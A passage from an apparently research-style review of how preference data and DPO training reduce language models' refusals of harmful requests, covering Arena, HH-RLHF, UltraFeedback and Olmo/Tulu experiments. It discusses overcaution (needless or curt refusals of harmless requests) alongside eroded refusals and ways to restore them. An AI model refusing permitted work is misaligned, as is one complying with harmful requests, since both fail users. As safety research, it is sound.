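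The published examples are mostly fiction with sexual, fetishistic or violent themes, whereas AdvBench includes requests about malware and fraud. The clearest votes against refusals may therefore concern different kinds of requests from those researchers use to measure refusal erosion. Training on these votes could still affect how models respond to both kinds, because refusals of different requests share much of their wording.

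Arena voters also seem to prefer some unsafe content even when neither answer refuses. Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused (8.8% of the data), and the penalty for avoiding sexual content did not change. Deleting refusals from the dataset would therefore leave some of the preference for unsafe answers.

In HH-RLHF, which was labelled by crowdworkers, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Leaving out actionable advice on harmful or unethical acts raised it by the same amount. But expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question also lowered the win rate by 14 points, and this feature was active in 23% of pairs, compared with 9% for engaging with violent or illegal requests.

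The figures of −31 and −14 do not show how two groups of people would judge the same refusals, because the Arena feature covers refusals in general, while the HH-RLHF feature covers only refusals of violent or illegal requests. The judges also had different tasks. Arena visitors write their own requests and vote for the answer they prefer, whereas Anthropic had some crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers and choose the more harmful of the two. That instruction alone could explain much of the difference between the figures, even if the same people had done both tasks.

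### PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3

PRISM's annotators strongly favoured responses that engaged with the question. Giving an informative answer of several sentences, instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, raised the win rate by 44 points, while declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. But PRISM steered people towards subjects such as abortion, religion and politics, where a refusal is more likely to be evasive than protective. The annotators also liked neutral language and disliked definitive opinions, so they wanted a balanced answer.

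In PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 34 points, and this occurred in 27% of pairs. Advice on committing or concealing wrongdoing lowered the win rate by 30 points. Brief replies without explanation lowered it by 28 points, which suggests that refusals did better when they gave reasons.

The Tulu 3 result is more surprising because the labels came from an AI model. Answers that fulfilled requests against content guidelines, instead of refusing, had a win rate 10 points higher. The developers had GPT-4o rate answers on the four qualities used in UltraFeedback, which do not include harmlessness. Those instructions gave GPT-4o no explicit reason to reward a refusal, though its ratings might have been different if they had covered safety.

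Developers often combine several preference datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that such mixtures can contain contradictory signals. For example, a mixture of Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF would contain some pairs that make refusals of harmful requests less likely and others that make them more likely. The net effect would depend on how many pairs of each kind there were and how strongly the model responded to them.

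### Human voters and AI judges on the same answers

Preference datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their judges, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. Two studies of an older Arena release come closer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, began with 57,477 comparisons and kept the 49,938 that had a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that was 88% accurate. It distinguished ethical refusals, which cite harm or social norms, from technical refusals, which cite something the model cannot do, such as looking up live data.

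In the Arena data, ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36% and technical refusals won 16%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4%. The penalty was smaller for clearly sensitive prompts, such as those about illegal activity, and for refusals that were more detailed and closer to the user's request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user experiment, similarly found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. Some of the Arena penalty therefore probably reflects needless or curt refusals, and a vote against one of those does not mean the voter wanted harmful help.

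In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to judge the same prompts and answer pairs. The table gives the estimated change in win rate compared with an ordinary answer, after controlling for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of competing answer.

| Judge | Ethical refusal (points) | Technical refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena users | −32 | −20 |
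| GPT-4o | −12 | −20 |
| Llama 3 70B | −23 | −29 |

GPT-4o judged technical refusals as harshly as people did, but judged ethical ones much more leniently. Pasch suggests that models trained to follow safety guidelines treat an ethical refusal as responsible behaviour.

Ordinary DPO needs a winner in each comparison, so ties are excluded when these judgements become training data. Ethical refusals lost 51% of the human-judged comparisons and tied 41%, which means they lost about 86% of those with a winner. With GPT-4o as judge, they lost 50% and won 31%, or about 62% losses excluding ties. Relabelling this Arena data with GPT-4o would therefore reduce the pressure against ethical refusals but would not reverse it.

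That finding does not apply directly to UltraFeedback. Pasch's judges chose the better of two answers under a standard prompt, whereas in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer on four listed qualities. The Tulu 3 result shows that an AI judge can favour compliance when it works from such a list.

### The audit of HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has a reputation as a safety dataset, yet many of its preferred answers are not refusals at all. It has two parts. In the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful answer. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and identified the more harmful of two, without a definition of harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random 10% of the harmless part, about 4,200 conversations, and sorted the chosen answers into three groups:

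- 11.8% were acceptable. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. They were harmless only because the model failed, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the question or saying that it did not understand.
- 43.7% were harmful, and won only because the other answer was worse.

If these shares hold for all 42,000 conversations in the harmless part, only about 5,000 of the chosen answers are acceptable, in a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. The researchers call the third group an "illusion of choice", since the crowdworkers had no harmless answer to pick. DPO would still raise the relative probability of the harmful answers they chose, because the only human judgement its loss uses is which answer won.

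The large unhelpful group is a different problem because a model could learn from it to say "sorry, I don't understand" to a harmful request, and a test that searches for apologies would count this as a refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues found such replies in models they trained on the full dataset. Their labels also have limits because the researchers sorted the conversations themselves and read each one only once.

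*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) appears to contradict the finding that HH-RLHF rewards refusing harmful requests. It reports that about 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected responses are refusals, and concludes that refusal does little to distinguish them. Adding a refusal indicator to a reward model raised its AUC only from 0.74 to 0.76, while a toxicity score raised it to 0.80.

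The refusal rate is hard to believe. Nearly three quarters of HH-RLHF consists of requests for advice on subjects such as cooking and holidays. Even in the harmless part, acceptable and unhelpful answers together make up only 56% of chosen answers in Chehbouni and colleagues' sample. Oprea and Bâra do not describe how they detected refusals. One possible explanation is that they searched whole conversations, which are identical in the two columns except for the last reply. They give an average "response" length of about 950 characters, which would fit a whole conversation better than a single reply. Counting the shared text would make the refusal rates in the two columns look almost equal whatever the crowdworkers preferred.

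Refusal could be a weak predictor overall in this dataset because it is often the better answer in the harmless part and usually the worse one in the helpful part. Averaging over both parts can hide two strong, opposite preferences. The study therefore gives little reason to doubt the Arena result, which comes from a different dataset with different judges.

### UltraFeedback and a safety scorer

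UltraFeedback matters most for the experiment by Lu and colleagues, since their models lost refusals after DPO on it. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examined the widely used binarized version, which reduces GPT-4's four scores to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. It rescored 500 randomly chosen pairs with other reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general-purpose model trained without UltraFeedback, agreed with the original ranking on 73.0% of pairs, and ArmoRM-8B, also general-purpose, agreed on 74.6%.

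ArmoRM can also produce a separate safety score, learned from BeaverTails. That score agreed with UltraFeedback's ranking on 45.2% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance (two-sided $p = 0.033$). *Helpful or Safe?* concludes that the labels reflect one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. An agreement rate of 45.2% on 500 pairs is only 24 fewer agreements than expected by chance. Most random UltraFeedback pairs concern ordinary tasks, where a safety score may reflect features such as caution or brevity instead of real danger. Agreement with such a score also does not measure how often UltraFeedback's labels rank a refusal of a harmful request below a harmful answer. To measure that, researchers would have to identify the harmful prompts, count the pairs in which exactly one answer refuses, and record which answer won.

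### The datasets compared

| Dataset | Size | Who labelled it | Prompts and answers | Direction on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons | Visitors to the site | Visitors' own prompts; answers from two models that the site picks | Against: refusing −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 training and 8,550 test pairs | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' requests for advice and attempts to provoke harm; answers from Anthropic's models | For refusing crime: engaging with violent or illegal requests −14. Against deflecting: −14 |
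| PRISM | About 8,000 conversations | Paid participants | Participants' questions, often on contentious subjects; answers from 21 models | Against: informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply +44 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | About 167,000 pairs across its versions | People and AI together | Mostly questions about harmful subjects; answers from Llama-family models | For: fulfilling a harmful request −34 |
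| Tulu 3 preference data | About 270,000 pairs | GPT-4o | Existing prompt collections; answers from many models, including Tulu's own | Against: fulfilling requests that break content guidelines +10 |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, about 340,000 pairs | GPT-4 | Existing prompt collections; answers from a pool of 17 models | No direct figure; 45.2% agreement with a safety scorer |

The point figures come from Movva and colleagues. Each figure describes a slightly different feature, so their signs are safer to compare than their sizes.

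Whether labels favour refusal or compliance is more closely related to the judge's instructions and the kind of request than to whether people or an AI did the labelling, which does not predict it. The datasets that reward refusing harmful requests are the ones whose developers explicitly asked about harm. Human labels favour refusing violent or illegal requests in HH-RLHF but count against refusals in Arena, and GPT-4o's labels in the Tulu 3 data also favour compliance.

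### Flipping 1,000 Arena labels

Movva and colleagues tested whether the refusal pairs in Arena are too few to matter. They trained a reward model, starting from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on the original Arena labels, then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and trained the reward model again. RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, includes a set of safety questions on which guessing gives a score of 25%.

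With the original labels, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, which is so far below chance that it shows the model had learned to prefer the wrong answers. With 1,000 labels flipped, its accuracy was 46.2%. Its scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

A small group of pairs can therefore have a large influence on what a reward model learns about safety. But even the improved model was wrong on more than half of the safety questions. Flipping the 1,000 pairs also removes examples that favour not refusing and adds examples that favour refusing. Deleting the same pairs instead would separate the two effects.

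This experiment tested a reward model, not a chatbot trained with DPO. A reward model only scores finished answers, but a chatbot has to write them, and it starts from an SFT checkpoint that may already refuse most harmful requests. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can also lower the probability of a chosen refusal, so labelling the refusal as preferred does not guarantee that the model will refuse more. Movva and colleagues' result fits earlier training experiments they cite, in which Arena data made models less safe, but they did not train a chat model on the flipped labels.

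Reversing the 1,000 labels also changed how chat models rank. When Movva and colleagues recomputed Arena's ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who wants a high place on the original leaderboard therefore has a reason to make a model refuse less, even if the model isn't trained on Arena votes.

### Correlation, changing data and small numbers

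All the dataset audits above report correlations. Comparing two answers to the same prompt rules out differences between prompts as a source of error. But an answer that refuses may also differ from the other answer in tone, detail or general quality, and controlling for length does not remove those differences. For example, voters might be objecting more to a lecturing tone than to the refusal itself.

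Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tried to isolate the effect of refusing itself, using logs of real conversations in which the same model received nearly identical prompts but refused some and answered others, because models choose tokens partly at random. There was enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue the conversation, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The result suggests that refusals put some users off and that the size of the effect depends on the model and its users, although leaving a conversation is not the same as voting against an answer.

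DPO raises the relative probability of whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, whether or not it caused the vote. The reason voters reject refusals therefore matters less for predicting how much training will erode them than for fixing the data. If voters mainly dislike curt refusals, a developer might be able to get them to choose refusals by wording them better, without changing the labels.

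Chatbot Arena data also varies between releases. The site chooses which models to pair, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that it changes how often each model appears as models join and retire. A release from a period with more cautious models would contain more refusals. Pasch used a different release from Movva and colleagues, who also removed many mathematics and coding questions, which probably raised the share of refusals in what was left. Refusal results from models trained on Arena data will be hard to compare with these audits unless researchers say which release they used and what they filtered out.

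Refusals are rare in general preference data. Chiang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 3% of Arena requests as unsafe. In the release that Pasch studied, 2,655 answers, or 2.6% of the total, were ethical refusals. At the rates he found, roughly 1,350 of them lost and 210 won, in almost 50,000 comparisons. Ethical refusals clearly lose far more often than they win, but a random sample of a few thousand pairs might contain only a hundred or so that penalise one. Two DPO runs on different samples could therefore include noticeably different numbers of these pairs.

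The labels also don't record the reason for each judgement. A refusal may have lost because the judge thought the request was harmless, disliked the wording or wanted the harmful answer. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) proposes storing those reasons. A language model tags each prompt and answer with details such as the topic, whether the user wants actionable steps and whether the answer refuses. Eight written rules turn the tags into a verdict. Helpful compliance ranks highest, followed by justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and finally harmful compliance.

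An auditor could use such records to separate the pairs that correct over-refusal from those that penalise a justified refusal. The tags can still be wrong, and in a check on 200 prompts, the language model returned no usable tags for eight, all harmful prompts about self-harm. The method has also been tried on only 465 training pairs.

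## Open models before and after DPO, and reruns with edited data

A preference dataset can reward compliance without making the trained model refuse less, because pairs about harmful requests may be too rare to matter or other pairs may outweigh them. Some developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage, so outsiders can compare the model before and after DPO. In three open model families, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, safety is worse after DPO than after SFT. Researchers have also repeated the DPO stage with edited data, which tests whether the preference pairs caused the change.

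### Safety scores at each stage

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, gives each of four model sizes a safety score averaged over several tests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and a second benchmark, AILuminate, and measured the share of answers that a Claude model judged unsafe. Olmo 3 has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. The Tulu 3 scores come from *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the DPO stage from the released SFT checkpoint. Its tests include many disguised harmful requests, so its scores are not comparable with those for OLMo 2.

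| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Safety score (higher is safer) | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Safety score | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Safety score | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Safety score | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |
| Tulu 3 70B | Safety score, harder tests | 91.1 | 77.5 | – |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | 3.0 | Higher | 3.9 |
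| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Unsafe answers, AILuminate (%) | 4.8 | Higher | 9.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | 8.9 | Higher | 7.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Unsafe answers, AILuminate (%) | 13.8 | Higher | 15.3 |

Safety got worse during DPO in every model. The OLMo 2 safety scores fell by 0.9 to 4.0 points, with no steady trend by size. A 0.9-point fall in a single run could be chance, but the scores fell at all four sizes. Other abilities improved at the same time. The 32-billion-parameter model's average over ten tests, including safety, rose from 61.7 to 68.8.

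Reinforcement learning had mixed effects. It lowered all four OLMo 2 scores further, and the largest model lost 6.0 points, about three times its loss in DPO. In Olmo 3, it partly reversed the damage on SORRY-Bench, and the Think model ended with fewer unsafe answers than after SFT. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. In some versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, 10.3% of SORRY-Bench answers were unsafe after training that rewarded following instructions, 35.1% after mathematics training and 55.7% after training on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the pretrained model.

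The released OLMo 2 models lost far less after DPO than Lu and colleagues' OLMo 2 models, which lost 24 and 32 points after DPO on UltraFeedback. The released 1-billion-parameter model, close to theirs in size, lost only 3.3 points. The two studies used different tests and preference data, so the gap does not show that either dataset is safer.

### A ranking of values that mostly tracks refusal

Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) found a similar pattern in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct without using a standard safety test. They ranked the values that the model's answers expressed at each stage of training. Their test has 43,960 queries, each of which sets two values from a list of 265 against each other. For every query, a Claude model wrote 14 sample answers, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly supporting each value. A judge model compared Olmo's answer with these samples to determine which value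 the answer favoured more. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results to give each value a score.

The ranking changed most during SFT and DPO and little during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, rose in SFT and fell in DPO. Values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose in DPO.

Refusal confounds the ranking, so what looks like a change in the model's priorities may partly be a change in how often it refuses. For some values, the sample answers showing the strongest support are consistently refusals. A model can score highly on respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining a request. If training makes the model refuse less, its scores on all these values will fall together, even if its other answers stay the same.

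To check this, Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score, which was the share of its most supportive sample answers that were refusals. They concluded that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less. The value rankings of many commercial models were also related to the refusal scores. Claude models tended to favour values with high scores, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to favour values with low scores.

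The researchers then built a second test from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was willing to answer, with no refusals among the sample answers. Changes in the values still correlated with their original refusal scores, though less strongly. DPO may therefore have reduced general caution as well as outright refusals. The study adds evidence that Olmo refused less often on a broad range of subjective questions, but a ranking of values does not measure how many percentage points its refusal rate fell.

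### What else changes between SFT and DPO

A lower score after DPO does not show that the preference labels caused the fall, because several parts of the training change at once:

- **The mixture of tasks.** *Alignment Pretraining* lists 227,579 examples of tool use in Olmo 3's SFT data and none in its preference data. The preference data instead adds 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns.
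- **The source of the answers.** OLMo 2's developers built its SFT data from existing instruction datasets and synthetic examples. For DPO, they collected answers from 20 models and from early versions of OLMo 2 itself.
- **The length of training.** In Bhalla and colleagues' runs with Llama-3.1-8B, SFT made two passes through 2.15 million examples, while DPO made one pass through about 260,000 pairs.

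DPO also changes the loss function. A model might lose some of its refusals because it trains for longer on data with few harmful requests, regardless of which answers the judge preferred.

Training settings also affect refusals. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* compares learning rates for DPO using an average score that leaves out safety. A developer who picks the rate with the best average could make the model refuse less often without noticing.

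Comparisons between model sizes have similar problems. OLMo 2's developers used one SFT mixture for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and a slightly different one for the other two sizes. For the second mixture, they removed examples that mentioned a cutoff date, partly because these seemed to make models open with "As an AI language model". Refusals often open this way, so the edit might have affected them too.

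A stronger test starts from the same SFT checkpoint each time and changes only the preference data.

### Swapping the labels on 16,000 Olmo 3 pairs

Sun and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint twice on 16,000 pairs from Olmo 3's preference data, once with the original labels and once with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. With the labels swapped, values with high refusal scores rose. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the difference must come from which answers were labelled as chosen.

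The swapped labels also changed the values more than the original labels did. Sun and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing caution is easier than reversing it. If so, a developer might need fewer pairs to protect refusals than to remove them.

The researchers also trained Olmo on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, and it became less safe even though the chosen answers were generally safer than the rejected ones. They think this happened because the chosen answers were much less safe than Olmo's own answers would have been. This fits the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, who found many harmful answers among the chosen ones.

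### Editing Dolci and the Tulu 3 data

Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used Dolci, the training data behind Olmo 3, for most of their experiments. They ran DPO on Dolci's 259,922 preference pairs with Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. They also trained the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on its own preference data, about 337,000 pairs.

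To find pairs that might weaken refusals, the researchers first fed harmful and harmless prompts to each SFT model and averaged its hidden states for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. An answer gets a high refusal score if its hidden states point strongly in that direction. They then tried two main ways of using the scores.

The simpler method was to filter out the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's refusal score exceeded the chosen answer's by the most, about 13,000 pairs in Dolci. Most of these pairs train the model to comply instead of refusing.

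The other method, reward shaping, keeps every pair but changes the loss on each one to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \lambda\,(s_c - s_r)\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the margin from the ordinary DPO loss, $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ is a negative number. Suppose $\lambda$ is −2 and the two scores differ by 1.5. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With shaping, the weight drops to 0.05 if the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses, and rises to 0.95 if the reverse is true. The model therefore learns little from pairs that favour compliance and more from pairs that favour refusal.

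For each model, the table shows the average share of harmful answers across the safety tests and the share of harmless requests it answered from the WildJailbreak benchmark.

| Model | Measure (%) | SFT | Ordinary DPO | DPO after filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
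| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful answers | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful answers | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | Harmful answers | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 85.6 |

Ordinary DPO raised the share of harmful answers in all four models, by 1.2 to 12.3 percentage points. It also made every model answer more harmless requests, so it corrected some over-refusal. Together, these results suggest penalised refusals or carry-over more than likelihood displacement.

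Filtering brought harmful answers back to the SFT level in Llama and below it in the other three models. All four still answered more harmless requests than after SFT, and their accuracy on general tests stayed within about one point of ordinary DPO. This strongly suggests that a small group of pairs caused much of the increase in harmful answers. The filtered models may have become safer than their SFT checkpoints because the remaining data still included pairs that reward refusing.

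Reward shaping reduced harmful answers further, but it also made three of the models refuse more harmless requests. Olmo 3 7B answered only 80.4% of harmless requests, fewer than before DPO, so part of its apparent safety came from refusing more requests of every kind. The 32-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this problem.

For the two smaller models, the researchers tried several settings of each method and reported the best, which probably makes the edits look somewhat more effective than they are. This matters less for filtering in the two larger models, where they tried only one setting and harmful answers still fell sharply.

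DPO on Dolci raised harmful answers by 6.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B but by only 1.2 in Olmo 3 7B, so the starting model matters as well as the dataset. These two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to pretraining. Harmful answers rose most with the Tulu 3 data, but that run also used the largest model. No model was trained on both datasets, so these results cannot show which one erodes refusals more.

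### Predicting the change, and where filtering failed

Before running DPO, Bhalla and colleagues also tried to predict what it would change. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguished the chosen answers in Dolci from the rejected ones, then compared Llama's answers before and after DPO. Their predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). The prompts for this comparison came from Dolci, so the predictions might be less accurate for other kinds of requests.

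Some of the pairs used fiction to justify a harmful request. The chosen answer accepted the story and complied, while the rejected answer refused. After DPO, Llama became more likely to answer similar requests.

Removing the pairs on a topic did not always undo what the model had learned about it. One group of pairs, about 0.3% of the dataset, rewarded crude fan fiction over a polite refusal. A judge scored how strongly the model's stories showed the typical features of this genre. The average score was 3.26 after SFT and 3.87 after DPO. When the researchers removed the group and repeated DPO, the score was 3.91. They suggest that the SFT data had already taught the model to write such stories, and that other preference pairs then strengthened this tendency.

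### Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire has a financial interest in showing that its methods work. *Predictive Data Debugging*, its summary of the research for a wider audience, says that the company has built the methods into its product, Silico, and invites readers to sign up. Goodfire's claims about how well the edits work therefore call for caution, and independent researchers should repeat the experiments.

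Besides Goodfire, Sun and colleagues and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also found that DPO made Olmo 3 less safe. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) presented Goodfire's result as a real regression too, and linked part of it to pairs in Dolci whose preferred response complies with a harmful request. Ai2 made Dolci, so it had little reason to exaggerate this flaw, though it did use the case to promote open training data.

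### Removing or swapping 30,000 OLMo 2 pairs

An overall safety score can miss a large change in how a model responds to one kind of request. OLMo 2 7B's score fell by only 0.9 points during DPO, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) found that the model had begun to comply with many harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The SFT model refused one request to spread false information all 100 times, with or without a 50-word limit. The DPO model also refused it without the limit, but complied in 95% of attempts when the limit was added.

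Xiao and Aranguri built a probe to find the training pairs responsible. They took 150 prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied with only when the formatting instruction was present. For each prompt, they ran the DPO model's harmful answer and the SFT model's refusal through the SFT model, then subtracted the refusal's average hidden states from the harmful answer's. The probe was the average of these differences. Adding it to the SFT model's hidden states made that model comply too, but only when the prompt included a formatting instruction.

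They then ranked about 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matched the probe. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly requests for crude or sexual fiction, where the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen answers were refusals, some of them needless, such as one that declined to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The dataset therefore trained the model both to comply and to refuse.

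Finally, the researchers edited the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They tested the resulting models on 120 harmful requests from real conversations that included formatting instructions, and sampled 100 answers to each request.

| Edit to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers, relative to ordinary DPO | Effect on mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No clear change |
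| Swap the labels on the same 30,000 pairs | 78% | Small fall |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No clear change |

Swapping the labels on the 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, gives the clearest evidence about cause because it leaves the prompts, the answers and the number of pairs unchanged. Removing the pairs and swapping their labels each slightly increased over-refusal, so some of the pairs had probably taught the model to answer harmless requests.

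The 84% figure is harder to interpret. The researchers ranked the source models in four ways, giving four different sets to remove, and 84% is the result for the most effective set. This edit also removes far more data. If the 20 source models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs. A model with less preference training may keep more of its refusals for that reason alone.

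## Experiments that train the same model on different preference data

To compare how different datasets affect a model's refusals, researchers have to train a copy of the same SFT checkpoint on each dataset and give every copy the same tests. Removing pairs from one dataset can show which of them weaken refusals, but it doesn't allow this comparison. A broad comparison from 2024 found that Chatbot Arena data made a model much less safe, while other datasets barely changed its safety score. Later experiments changed fewer things at once. One of them, on models that use tools, found that most of the effect of safety training remained after later training for helpfulness.

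### Fourteen datasets and one starting model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, starting each run from Tulu 2 13B, a chat model that had been through SFT but not preference training. Two of the datasets are versions of UltraFeedback that use GPT-4's scores differently to choose the preferred response. Each run made three passes through the data with $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, settings they had chosen in trial runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

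The safety score averages two tests. ToxiGen measures how often a model writes toxic text about groups of people, and XSTest measures how well it separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. The SFT model scored 91.8.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Safety score after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2024 release) | People | 34,269 | 58.1 | −33.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023 release) | People | 20,465 | 67.3 | −24.5 |
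| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | AI | 19,465 | 89.5 | −2.3 |
| SHP-2 | Online votes | 500,000 | 90.4 | −1.4 |
| Orca Pairs | AI | 12,859 | 90.5 | −1.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 90.7 | −1.1 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 91.5 | −0.3 |
| PRM800k (mathematics) | People | 6,949 | 91.9 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, average of separate scores | AI | 60,908 | 91.9 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 92.1 | +0.3 |
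| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 92.5 | +0.7 |
| StackExchange | Online votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | +0.8 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 93.1 | +1.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 93.1 | +1.3 |

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. This fits later audits, in which Arena users voted heavily against refusals. But it doesn't show that human judges in general share this preference, since human labels from AlpacaFarm, HelpSteer and HH-RLHF changed the score very little. HH-RLHF even raised it slightly in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, whereas Olmo 3 became less safe when Sun and colleagues trained it on the harmless part of that dataset, so the same data can apparently affect different models in opposite ways.

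The amount of data does not explain the Arena result. Both Arena sets are much smaller than UltraFeedback, and when the researchers cut HH-RLHF, Nectar and StackExchange to 60,908 pairs each, the safety scores changed by at most 0.6 points.

Ivison and colleagues also trained on parts of UltraFeedback grouped by the source of the prompts, which allows a closer comparison at about 20,000 pairs. The safety score fell by 0.5 points with prompts from Flan (a collection of standard language tasks), by 4.3 with prompts from ShareGPT (a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations), and by 24.5 with the 2023 Arena data. Prompts from real users may therefore reduce safety somewhat even when GPT-4 ranks the answers, although a difference of four points between single runs could be partly chance.

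The quality of the answers made little difference to the safety scores. In another test, the researchers built three sets of 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with answers from the strongest, middling and weakest models in its pool. The models trained on them scored 90.1, 91.5 and 90.4 for safety, respectively.

The training algorithm mattered more, at least with the Arena data. The researchers repeated five of the runs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. With the 2023 Arena data, the safety score fell to 79.4, a drop about half as large as under DPO. With the other four datasets, scores under the two algorithms differed by less than a point.

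### What an unchanged safety score can hide

The UltraFeedback result seems to conflict with the experiment by Lu and colleagues, whose models lost between 10 and 32 points of their refusal rate after DPO on that dataset. Part of the explanation may be the way Ivison and colleagues scored XSTest. They used the F1 score, which for this test is

$$F_1 = \frac{2u}{u + s + 200},$$

where $u$ is the number of unsafe prompts that the model refuses, out of 200, and $s$ is the number of safe prompts that it refuses, out of 250. A model that refuses 190 unsafe prompts and 30 safe ones scores 90.5%. If DPO reduces those numbers to 170 and 5, the score rises to 90.7%, even though the model now refuses 10 percentage points fewer of the unsafe prompts.

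The unchanged score after DPO on UltraFeedback does not rule out erosion, because the model may have refused fewer unsafe prompts and also fewer safe ones. The Tulu 2 SFT model had an F1 score of 85.3%. In the most extreme case that fits the published averages, it refused every unsafe prompt and about 70 safe ones before DPO, and 72% of the unsafe prompts and no safe ones afterwards. That case is unlikely, but a smaller shift of the same kind is quite possible. The average also does not show how much of the Arena loss came from toxic text and how much from lost refusals.

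### Changes that begin in SFT

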